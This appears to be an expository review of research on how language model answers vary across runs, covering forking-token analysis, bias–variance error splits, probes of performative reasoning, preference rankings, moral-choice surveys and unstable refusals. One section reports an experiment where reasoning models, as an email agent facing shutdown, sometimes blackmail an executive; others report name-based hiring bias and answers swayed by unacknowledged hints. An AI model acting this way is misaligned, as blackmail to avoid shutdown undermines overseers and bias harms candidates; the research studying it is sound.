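*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) introduces Forking Paths Analysis, a way to plot how the distribution of final answers changes over the course of a text.

1. The model answers the question once. This text is the base path.
2. At each token of the base path, the researchers list the tokens that the model could have written there with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them.
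3. The model continues the text 30 times from each of these tokens.
4. A second language model extracts the final answer from every continuation.
5. The researchers combine the answers at each position, giving more weight to the more probable tokens, and plot the share of each answer against the position.

A forking token is one where a probable alternative would lead to a very different distribution. To find forks automatically, Bigelow and colleagues fitted a statistical model to detect sudden breaks in the curve. They tested GPT-3.5 on 30 questions from each of seven tasks. Analysing one text took about a million tokens and cost about $2.

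In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common final answer until token 34. At that token, the base path named Mia Sara, who was born in 1967, and nearly all continuations from then on ended with her as the answer. Confidence, measured from the distribution of answers, rose from about 40% at the first token of the base path to about 100% at the last.

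In a physics problem, the fork was the first digit of the result. The model gave 9 a 54% probability and 8 a 29% probability, and wrote "9.8". The equation in the model's previous sentence works out to 8.9, which was the correct option. Other forks were at tokens with no obvious importance. In a maths word problem, for example, the most likely answer changed at an opening bracket that introduced a detail the solution didn't need.

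The table shows how common forks were. Survival is the chance of sampling the whole text without picking an alternative that greatly shifts the distribution. With two possible answers, the threshold corresponds to a shift from 50/50 to about 92/8.

| Task | Texts with at least one sudden change | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking coin flips | 0% | 20% |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 30% |
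| Maths, multiple choice (AQuA) | 30% | 33% |
| Maths, free answer (GSM8K) | 27% | 18% |
| Knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 43% | 13% |
| Knowledge, several steps (HotpotQA) | 32% | 26% |
| Writing a story with one of two endings | 7% | 27% |

The coin-flip task had no sudden changes, but survival was only 20%. Many small risks could explain both. If every token has a 2% chance of leading elsewhere, survival over 80 tokens is $0.98^{80}$, or about 20%, and the distribution changes gradually.

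Noise may also have lowered the survival figures. Bigelow and colleagues' formula weights each continuation by its probability. If they sampled at temperature 1, probable continuations already appeared more often, so this weighting counts their probability twice and lets a few of the 30 dominate the result.

### Separating forks from sampling noise

Even without that weighting, 30 continuations give only a rough estimate. If an answer's true share is 50%, the standard error is 9 percentage points, so the estimates at two neighbouring tokens will often differ by 13 points even when the true share is the same at both.

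Bigelow, Zur and colleagues measured how much of the fluctuation is real in *Forking Fast* (2026). They ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a reasoning model of the same size, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They sampled 200 continuations for each probable next step, and up to 1,000 on two questions, generating almost 1.8 billion tokens in total.

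With more samples, the curves became smooth everywhere except at a few forks. The difference between two independent estimates shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, as expected if it is pure sampling noise. Most tokens therefore barely affect the final answer. The 2024 paper had described GPT-3.5's behaviour as more chaotic than its confident final answers suggest. The forks support that description, but some of the smaller fluctuations were probably measurement error.

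The smoothness also reduces the number of samples the analysis needs. The new method first looks for breaks in the curve and then averages neighbouring positions between them. When the researchers resampled at every fourth token with 30 continuations, this averaging improved accuracy as much as taking 3.3 times as many samples would have. At the largest forks, which appeared in 21 questions, the smoothed curve was slightly less accurate than the raw one.

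Skipping tokens also makes the estimates less accurate near forks. The estimated distribution there misplaced about 7% of the probability when the researchers resampled at every fourth token and 16% when they resampled at every sixteenth. Skipping therefore saves the most computation where the distribution changes little. The tests covered only small models, multiple-choice questions and continuations of at most 1,536 tokens, while current assistants can produce much longer reasoning.

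Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, resampled more sparsely. They cut a model's reasoning at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", had the model continue from each cut, and took the most common final answer. They tested seven models on AIME, which has 30 problems a year. Using the most common answer instead of the original one raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points (four problems) in 2024 and 10 points (three problems) in 2025. The answers also had lower entropy on problems the model had originally solved than on those it had not.

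These gains are hard to interpret. The original text used greedy decoding, and so did the continuations in half of the tests. A greedy continuation of a greedy text should reproduce the rest of that text exactly, so something other than random sampling must have changed the answers in those tests. The cause may be rounding or the length limit. Each call to the model could produce at most 8,192 new tokens, so a continuation from a late cut had more room to finish than the original did. Hammoud and colleagues also compared their method only with the single original answer. A majority vote over the same number of fresh attempts might have done as well.

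### Why one trace cannot explain a decision

When a reasoning text is one of many the model could have produced, reading it shows what the model wrote before deciding but not which parts affected the decision. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that finding those parts requires comparing many continuations with and without a given sentence, and applies this idea to four kinds of decision-making.

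In the first experiment, an AI system that handles a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Four reasoning models sometimes responded with blackmail. Macar and colleagues took 20 of these responses from each model and sampled 100 continuations from every sentence.

Removing a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model often writes the same thing again later. The researchers therefore counted how many removals it took before the idea stopped reappearing, and they call this number resilience. They then compared the outcomes of continuations where the idea never reappeared with those where the original sentence was present.

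Sentences about self-preservation, such as one saying that the system's survival comes first, disappeared after one to four removals and had almost no effect. The KL divergence between the two outcome distributions was 0.001 to 0.003. If the chance of blackmail were about 50%, this would change it by two to four percentage points. Macar and colleagues treat this as a null result but do not claim that it rules out self-preservation inside the model.

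Sentences that set out a plan had more effect, though this is partly due to how the measure works. If the reasoning never includes a plan to expose the affair, the text is unlikely to end in blackmail.

Researchers often test whether reasoning matters by inserting a handwritten sentence and checking whether the decision changes. In the second experiment, Macar and colleagues compared such sentences with sentences of the same meaning that the model produced when resampled at that point. Handwritten sentences, and sentences borrowed from other texts, hardly changed the rate of blackmail. The model's own sentences changed it much more, and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

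| Immediate effect of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: handwritten | Blackmail: resampled | Whistleblowing: handwritten | Whistleblowing: resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 11.4% | 14.0% | 7.1% |
| The text acknowledges it but keeps the plan | 10.7% | 21.1% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| The plan changes | 64.7% | 67.4% | 78.5% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, the two kinds of sentence changed the immediate plan about equally often. Their effects on the final decision differed more, which suggests that the model more often returned to its old plan after a handwritten sentence. So if a handwritten edit doesn't change the final decision, that is weak evidence that the reasoning has no influence.

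The third experiment used multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. Macar and colleagues chose 40 questions on which the hint made DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the hinted answer. For each question, they picked a text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first sentence of that text into a prompt without the hint, then the first two sentences, and so on, and sampled 100 continuations from each prompt.

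The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Unlike the sudden jump to Mia Sara, the increase was usually gradual, so no single sentence accounted for the hint's influence. The hint seems to have slightly changed the probabilities of many small steps. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint.

In the fourth experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job. The researchers varied only the names on the résumés, which suggested a Black or white woman or man. They used eight prompts that produced both yes and no decisions, with an average of 46% yes. They generated 500 reasoning texts for each résumé and name, resampled once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences to estimate how much each kind of sentence changed the chance of an interview.

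Remarks that the candidate was overqualified were among those that most reduced the candidate's chances. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the decision. Selecting sentences by how often they precede a rejection would therefore wrongly identify this one as influential.

The model also wrote different kinds of sentence for different names. Sentences favouring an answer were somewhat more common for the group that received that answer more often (correlation 0.25). In a separate analysis, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap between Black women and white men, but the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

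Macar and colleagues chose prompts on which the model's decision varied between runs because their method depends on that variation. If a model rejects a candidate in every run, all the continuations end the same way and no sentence appears to matter, even if the reasoning led to the rejection.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Resampling one text can show where a decision forks, but not whether longer reasoning generally makes decisions more variable. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by running models repeatedly on the same questions and splitting the error into two parts:

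$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how widely the separate runs spread around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

The sums run over the questions in a set. A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a value of 1 means its mistakes cancel out on average.

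Two models with the same error rate can have very different error-incoherence. Suppose both answer ten yes-or-no questions many times. Model A always gets the same three wrong and the other seven right. Model B gets each question wrong in 30% of runs. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the average bias and variance are as follows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.30 | 0.30 |
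| Bias² | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.21 |
| Error-incoherence | 0% | 70% |
| Error after a majority vote over 11 runs | 0.30 | 0.08 |

Rerunning the questions exposes model B's errors, and a vote corrects most of them. Neither helps with model A.

Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, all from 2025. The tasks included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU, the programming benchmark SWE-bench, and questions about an AI system's attitude to matters such as being shut down. On GPQA and MMLU, they took three samples with each of ten sets of example questions in the prompt, so the variance there reflects changes in the prompt as well as sampling.

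Across groups of questions sorted by average reasoning length, error-incoherence rose with length for the reasoning models on both GPQA and the safety questions. On SWE-bench, where a model works through a series of actions, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions.

Model size had a mixed effect on error-incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on all groups of MMLU questions. On the easiest questions, they also had lower error-incoherence than smaller models. On the hardest questions, their error-incoherence was the same or higher because bias fell faster than variance, though this trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but error-incoherence in Llama 3 models did not rise with size on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

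Mistakes in the benchmark could explain part of the result on easy questions. Hägele and colleagues assume all the answer keys are correct, but a corrected edition of MMLU flags problems in about 7% of its 5,700 questions. When an answer key is wrong, a strong model that gives the true answer in every run is counted as consistently wrong. As models improve, such questions make up more of their remaining errors, which would lower error-incoherence even if the models' real mistakes were as scattered as before.

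Combining several answers reduces variance. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to one over the group size, while the bias stayed the same. For model B in the example, averaging ten answers would reduce the variance from 0.21 to 0.021 and error-incoherence from 70% to 19%. Combining answers is practical for questions with a short answer, but much less so for a system that sends emails or deletes files, because it usually can't undo its actions and start again.

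### Whether length causes the variation

The models were wrong most often on the questions with the longest reasoning, so difficulty could explain both the length and the scattered errors. The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues for this kind of reason that the experiments are not enough to establish the paper's conclusion.

Hägele and colleagues partly address the problem by comparing runs on the same question. They split each question's runs at the median length and found substantially higher error-incoherence in the longer half on both GPQA and SWE-bench, even though the two halves had similar accuracy. Question difficulty can't explain this, since both halves contain the same questions.

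The comparison still doesn't show that length causes the variation, because the length of a run is partly random. A run that makes a mistake, reaches a contradiction and starts again is longer because of that mistake. On GPQA, some sets of example questions may also have led to both longer reasoning and different answers.

Varying the reasoning budget, a setting that controls how much a model may reason, comes closer to an experiment because the questions stay the same. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning alone made answers vary more, larger budgets should have increased error-incoherence. But a larger budget may also change how a model reasons, for example by leading it to check its work more often. On balance, the evidence better supports the view that long reasoning is a sign of difficulty within a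 run than the view that it causes variation.

Variation can still build up from step to step. Suppose that each step adds an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the model carries over a share $r$ of its earlier deviation. After $n$ steps, the variance is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1-r^{2n}}{1-r^2}$$

Without any correction ($r=1$), the variance after $n$ steps is $n\sigma^2$, which grows without limit. If each step corrects 10% of the earlier deviation ($r=0.9$), the variance levels off at about $5.3\sigma^2$.

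Hägele and colleagues observed a build-up of this kind in small models they trained to imitate a program searching for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Error-incoherence rose with the number of steps, and increasing model size reduced bias much more than variance. The team used greedy decoding and measured variance across different starting points, so the result reflects accumulated errors rather than random sampling.

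### Scattered errors and uncertainty

High error-incoherence can occur with low uncertainty, though the two are easily confused. For a single yes-or-no question that a model gets wrong in a share $e$ of runs, the variance is $e(1-e)$ and error-incoherence is $1-e$. If the leading answer is right, error-incoherence is 60% for a 60/40 decision and 98% for a 98/2 decision. It is higher for the decision that almost never changes because it describes the kind of errors a model makes, not how many. The variance is more informative here because it is half the chance that two runs disagree. It is 0.24 for the close decision and 0.02 for the clear one.

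The post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* makes a similar objection. Its example is a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias a thousand times smaller, which has an error-incoherence of almost 100% even though it is rarely wrong. By the same definition, a broken model that gives the same output to every question is perfectly coherent.

Uncertainty can also count as bias if a model expresses it the same way in every run. In their main tests on GPQA, Hägele and colleagues asked Sonnet 4 and the two OpenAI models for a probability for each option instead of a single choice. A model that assigns 50/50 in every run expresses maximum uncertainty between two options, but its variance is zero and all of its error counts as bias. If it instead assigns 90/10 in half of the runs and 10/90 in the other half, the average is still 50/50, but about 40% of the error comes from variance.

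Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI systems on complex tasks are likely to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The share of error due to variance can't establish how likely either kind of failure is, because it doesn't measure total error. Another post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that this share also combines at least three mechanisms that have different causes and need different remedies.

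### When the answer comes before the reasoning

Some reasoning texts contain no real fork because the model's internal state already points to the final answer when the text begins. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for such cases in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They compared three ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished text:

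- A probe, which is a small classifier, used the model's internal state. The researchers trained it to predict which option the model would eventually choose.
- In forced answering, they cut off the reasoning and made the model answer immediately.
- A monitor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text so far and judged whether it had settled on an answer.

On MMLU questions, many of which mainly require recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor could identify the answer only later. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved as the reasoning went on. The table shows how much the rate of improvement differed from the monitor's. A value near zero means the text and the internal state revealed the answer at a similar pace.

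| Model and test | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is clear for DeepSeek-R1 but weaker for GPT-OSS. In one example, the question was what "New World Order" meant. The probe's probability for one option was above 90% before the reasoning began and stayed there, while the text went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

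If the probe is right about these questions, new runs should nearly always reach the same answer, even though the wording of the reasoning varies. Boppana and colleagues did not test this by resampling, which they consider to require too much computation for models of this size. They did find that the probe was well calibrated, and used it to stop the reasoning early. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence on MMLU cut token use by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% cut token use by half and also kept 97% of the original accuracy.

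The researchers also checked whether reversals in the text, such as backtracking or a sudden realisation, are part of the performance. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1 to MMLU questions, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. These responses had 0.020 reversals per step, compared with 0.045 in the others, where the internal state left the answer more open. The paper's abstract states that reversals occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction, but a rate about twice as high doesn't support "almost exclusively".

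Some reversals coincide with a shift in the probe's prediction. In a question about Python 3, the probe at first predicted the answer that would be correct in Python 2. The difference between the versions appeared in the text at step 38, and the probe's prediction changed at around the same time. Across all responses, however, the timing was inconsistent. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a shift as at other times, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, reversals tended to come before the shift. The patterns also changed substantially when the researchers varied the number of steps or the size of shift they counted, so the word "Wait" does not reliably show when an answer changed.

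## Choices without a correct answer: preferences, moral dilemmas and refusals

Many decisions that people give to models have no correct answer. Suppose a model picks the first of two jokes as the funnier one in 60% of runs. Calibration does not apply here, since neither joke is the right answer. The variability may still be informative, but it could have several causes. The model may rate the jokes almost equally (indifference), it may apply standards that favour different jokes (conflict), or something unrelated to the jokes may affect the choice (noise).

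Economists have the same difficulty interpreting people's choices. As Si (2026) explains in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, a 60% share for option A can mean that everyone chooses A 60% of the time, or that 60% of people always choose A and the rest never do. Testing a single model doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the model might rank the options one way in some runs and another way in others.

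### Near-indifference or noise

Random-utility models are a standard way to describe inconsistent choices. They treat the value of each option as a quantity that varies around an average from one choice to the next, and the option with the higher value at that moment wins. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language models in *Utility Engineering*. In their version, each option has an average value $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the values follow a bell curve. The chance of choosing A over B is then

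$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. The formula describes choices as if these values existed, but it doesn't require the language model to compute them.

If the averages differ by 0.5 and both options have $\sigma = 1$, the formula gives A a 64% share. If the averages differ by 1 and both options have $\sigma = 2$, the share is also 64%. A single choice share is therefore not enough to distinguish two nearly equal options from two clearly different ones whose values fluctuate more. More comparisons between the same options won't help if all the options have the same $\sigma$, because doubling every $\mu$ and every $\sigma$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

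We can separate the two cases by measuring both against a fixed value. Suppose we add a bonus to option A, such as a sum of money, that is worth exactly 1 unit and adds no noise.

| | Gap in average value | $\sigma$ of each option | A chosen | A chosen with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close values, little noise | 0.5 | 1 | 64% | 86% |
| Larger gap, more noise | 1 | 2 | 64% | 76% |

A small bonus for one option changes the choice more when there is less noise. A nearly indifferent model should start to choose that option consistently, while a noisy model's choices should continue to vary.

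Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between a car and a sum of money, labelled A and B. It chose the car over $1,000, and it chose $10,000 over the car, in either order. With $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders, so it chose whichever option came first. Someone who repeated the $3,000 question many times in one order would probably get the same answer every time and might mistake indifference for a firm preference.

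Language models sometimes answer with the same letter even when the two options are swapped. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference when the prompt demands a choice. They therefore asked each question in both orders and averaged the results, so that a model that always answered "A" counted as choosing each option half the time. This made the random-utility model fit the choices of many language models better. When they had no clear preference, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B".

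A simpler explanation is a constant bias towards one letter, which would decide the outcome when the options are close enough. "Always A" would then show only that the preference is weaker than the bias. Suppose the car scores 1 higher than the other option and the letter A adds 4. At temperature 1, the model chooses the car 99% of the time when it is labelled A and 5% when it is labelled B. The average is 52%, but without the bias the model would choose the car 73% of the time. Averaging the score gaps (5 and −3) instead of the shares would recover the correct gap of 1. However, the gaps have to be estimated from the shares, and ten samples are too few to estimate a share as extreme as 99%.

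### How orderly the choices are

In their main experiment, Mazeika and colleagues described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They had 23 language models choose between pairs of these outcomes, usually ten times per prompt at temperature 1. They looked for cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. If every choice were a coin flip, a quarter of sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

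The fitted values also predicted choices on held-out pairs, more accurately for larger models. This accuracy measures whether the values identify the option a model chooses more often, but not whether they predict how often the model chooses it, which is what matters for interpreting variability.

The fitted averages hardly changed with temperature in two OpenAI models, with correlations above 0.99. In free-text answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted average more than 60% of the time.

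Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have coherent value systems. The low rate of preference cycles shows that most of the choices fit one ranking, but it doesn't show whether the remaining inconsistency is noise around that ranking.

### A test for a single ranking

If all options are equally noisy, how often one is chosen over another depends only on the gap between their average values. If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, the gap between A and C is at least as large as either of the other two gaps. A should therefore beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. This rule is called strong stochastic transitivity.

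People's combined choices can break it even when every individual is consistent. In an experiment on snacks that Si analysed, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. The rule requires at least 84% for the last pair. Si shows that four groups with fixed tastes would produce exactly these numbers:

| Ranking, from best to worst | Share of people |
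|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks | 58% |
| Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's | 3% |

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* whether the same could be true within one language model. They tested seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks, each with 50 items (1,225 pairs). In the Moral Machine task, the model chose which of two people a runaway car should hit. In the other three, it chose which joke was funnier, which US city was larger or which isotope had the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels.

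For every three items, ranked by how often they won overall, the researchers measured how far the choices fell short of the rule:

$$\max\big(\max(p_{AB},\,p_{BC}) - p_{AC},\;0\big)$$

Here $p_{AB}$ is the share of choices that favour A over B. Measured shares vary by chance, so some shortfall is expected even if the rule holds. The test therefore estimates how much shortfall a single noisy ranking would produce.

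1. It calculates each item's average share of wins against all the others.
2. It fits a curve that predicts the choice share for a pair from the difference between the two items' averages. The curve may have any shape as long as it never falls.
3. It simulates 1,000 datasets from that curve, with as many choices per pair as in the real data.
4. It compares the average shortfall in the real data with the average shortfalls in the simulations.

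The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly all combinations of model and task. This was still true when the researchers tested each wording and order separately, which rules out the mixing of prompts as the explanation. The excess was mostly between 1 and 9 percentage points, and for most models it was largest on the moral dilemmas.

### Several rankings in one model

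Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five rankings. It first picks ranking $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. It then flips a fair coin with probability $\alpha_k$, and otherwise chooses according to the gap between the two items' scores, $\theta$, in that ranking:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{kA}-\theta_{kB})}}\right]$$

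The effective number of rankings is the exponential of the entropy of the $\pi_k$ in nats. It is 2 for two rankings with equal weight and about 1.4 for a 90/10 split. The table compares this number with the excess shortfall within fixed prompts.

| Model | Moral dilemmas: excess shortfall (points) | Moral dilemmas: effective rankings | City populations: excess shortfall (points) | City populations: effective rankings |
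|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.8 | 4.9 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 9.2 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 8.6 | 2.9 | 0.02 | 1.1 |

The fitted model usually predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives, and small or absent for the jokes, even though the fit found more than one ranking for the jokes in five of the seven models. Values near 5 are also doubtful, because the fit allowed at most five rankings and recovered five less reliably than four in tests on simulated data.

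Failing the transitivity test is not by itself evidence that a model has several rankings. Gemma 4 31B failed it on the moral dilemmas, yet the fit produced just one ranking. Across models, a larger excess shortfall was not associated with more rankings.

One reason may be that the test assumes the same noise for every option. Chawla and colleagues say the test rules out the model that Mazeika and colleagues used, but that model gives each option its own $\sigma$ and can break the rule with a single ranking. Suppose A, B and C have average values of 1, 0.5 and 0, with $\sigma$ of 0.1, 0.1 and 3. A then beats B almost every time but beats C only 63% of the time.

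Separate values of $\sigma$ can't explain a true cycle, because the option with the higher average always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues report one such cycle in GPT-OSS 20B. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. However, the test measures all shortfalls, and many need not involve a cycle.

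Some comparisons may also be harder than others. Si shows how to distinguish this from a mixture of rankings in certain cases. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, a mixture of fixed rankings must place A above C at least 80% of the time, because rankings that put B above A have at most 10% of the weight, and so do rankings that put C above B. If A beat C only 60% of the time, that would point to a difficult comparison between A and C. In the two human experiments that Si analysed, differences between people explained the data better than difficult comparisons did. Chawla and colleagues compared their mixture only with models that have a single ranking and no differences in difficulty.

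### Conflicting values or confusion

Even when several rankings fit a model's choices best, they may not represent competing values. Most of the seven models appeared to mix several rankings of cities by population, even though populations have correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two rankings with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in its dominant ranking. This is uncertainty about a fact, but the statistics look the same as when a model weighs conflicting considerations.

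Rankings of moral choices are easier to interpret as values when they have a recognisable theme. In the Moral Machine data from people, the ranking with the largest weight, 59%, favoured sparing children and pregnant women. Another, with a weight of 26%, favoured sparing law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembled the first of these, with a correlation of 0.68. The rankings in Gemma 3 12B had no such theme. For example, one favoured sparing pregnant women but sacrificing a child in a stroller.

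Each comparison was a separate request, so the experiment can't show whether a model would keep to one ranking throughout a conversation. If it did, two users could each get consistent advice based on opposite priorities. If it instead switched rankings between questions, a single user would get contradictory advice.

### A survey of moral choices

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023), an early large survey of moral choices, measured separately how much a model's answers varied when a question was repeated verbatim and how much they varied when it was reworded. The survey gave 28 models 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 high-ambiguity ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. Each scenario offered two actions, and human annotators had checked that one was clearly preferable in the low-ambiguity scenarios.

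The researchers presented every scenario in six forms, combining three ways of asking with two orders of the actions. They sampled each form five times for low-ambiguity scenarios and ten times for high-ambiguity ones, at temperature 1. The entropy of all a model's answers to a scenario then splits into two parts:

$$H(\text{all forms together}) = \text{average } H(\text{each form}) + \text{divergence between forms}$$

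The average entropy measures how uncertain the choice is once the form is fixed. The divergence measures how much the answers depend on the form, and the survey's consistency score is 1 minus this divergence. Two models can both choose the first action in half of their answers for different reasons:

| | Share choosing the first action, by form | Average entropy | Divergence | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
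| Uncertain but consistent | 50% in all six | 1 bit | 0 | 1 |
| Certain but inconsistent | 100% in three, 0% in three | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |

If someone repeated only one form of the question, the first model would appear to choose at random and the second would appear to strongly favor one answer.

Both patterns appeared in the survey. On low-ambiguity scenarios, most models chose the preferable action with high probability, but six of the smallest did not. Three small OpenAI models answered each question form almost consistently, but their answers differed between forms. Three small models from Google and the research group BigScience were uncertain in every form. The combined entropy was high for all six, and only splitting it into its components shows that wording was the main cause of the high entropy in the OpenAI models.

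Most models were uncertain in high-ambiguity scenarios, as one might hope. But seven models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Claude, usually favoured one action, typically by about 80 to 20. GPT-4, the two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also tended to agree on which action to favour, with pairwise correlations of at least 0.75.

Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences gave these models leanings that carried over to ambiguous cases. The reward formula from the discussion of post-training shows how a slight majority among raters could become a clear preference in the model. Suppose that raters and the base model both favour an action 55% of the time, that the model earns 1 point when a rater agrees with its choice and 0 otherwise, and that the penalty for moving away from the base model has a weight of 0.1. The favoured action then earns 0.1 points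 more on average (0.55 against 0.45). Dividing this by the penalty weight gives 1, which raises the score gap from 0.2 to 1.2, so the trained model chooses that action 77% of the time. Preference training can't be the whole explanation, because one of the seven models, Flan-T5-XL, had been trained only on academic tasks.

The survey may overstate the uncertainty of models that often failed to answer. If a model gave no valid answer to a scenario in a particular form, the researchers recorded a 50/50 split. A model that consistently declined to choose would therefore look maximally uncertain.

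### Stable within a model, different between models

The models in that survey are now old. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) included the same scenarios in *Quantifying AI Psychology*, a broader set of tests of nine models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. Responses to the questions without a definitive answer varied considerably between models. Responses also depended on the format. Mixtral-8x7B rated its extraversion at 2 out of 5 on a personality questionnaire, but its free-text responses to realistic situations scored 5. Forced choices may therefore be a poor guide to what a model writes when it can answer freely.

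In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models how likely a traveller was to choose each of 300 US airports as a destination, and ran similar tests for restaurants and products. They repeated each request up to 20 times at a temperature of 0.2. The most likely options settled quickly, and further repetition mainly changed the unlikely ones.

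Different models settled on different options. Llama models ranging from 8 to 405 billion parameters gave the same five most likely airports in less than 13% of cases. Changing the prompt, for instance by describing a different traveller, had less effect than changing the model's size. A stable preference can therefore be as arbitrary as the stable predictions of the retrained crime models, because another model would have produced a different preference just as reliably.

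Mazeika and colleagues found that models' values became more similar as the models became more capable, and Scherrer and colleagues found strong agreement among four commercial models. Huang and colleagues compared small models with large ones on more mundane topics, where developers have less reason to train models towards a particular answer. This may explain some of the difference.

### Refusals that change between runs

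Whether to refuse a harmful request is partly a choice without a correct answer, because developers' rules settle the clear cases but leave borderline requests to judgement. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often a model's decision changes when the same request is repeated. Larsen ran 876 harmful requests from two standard safety benchmarks on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received every request at four temperatures, with five random seeds per temperature, which gave 70,080 responses in total. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

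| Model | Requests with at least one change of label in 20 runs | Requests where fewer than 16 of 20 runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 11.8% |

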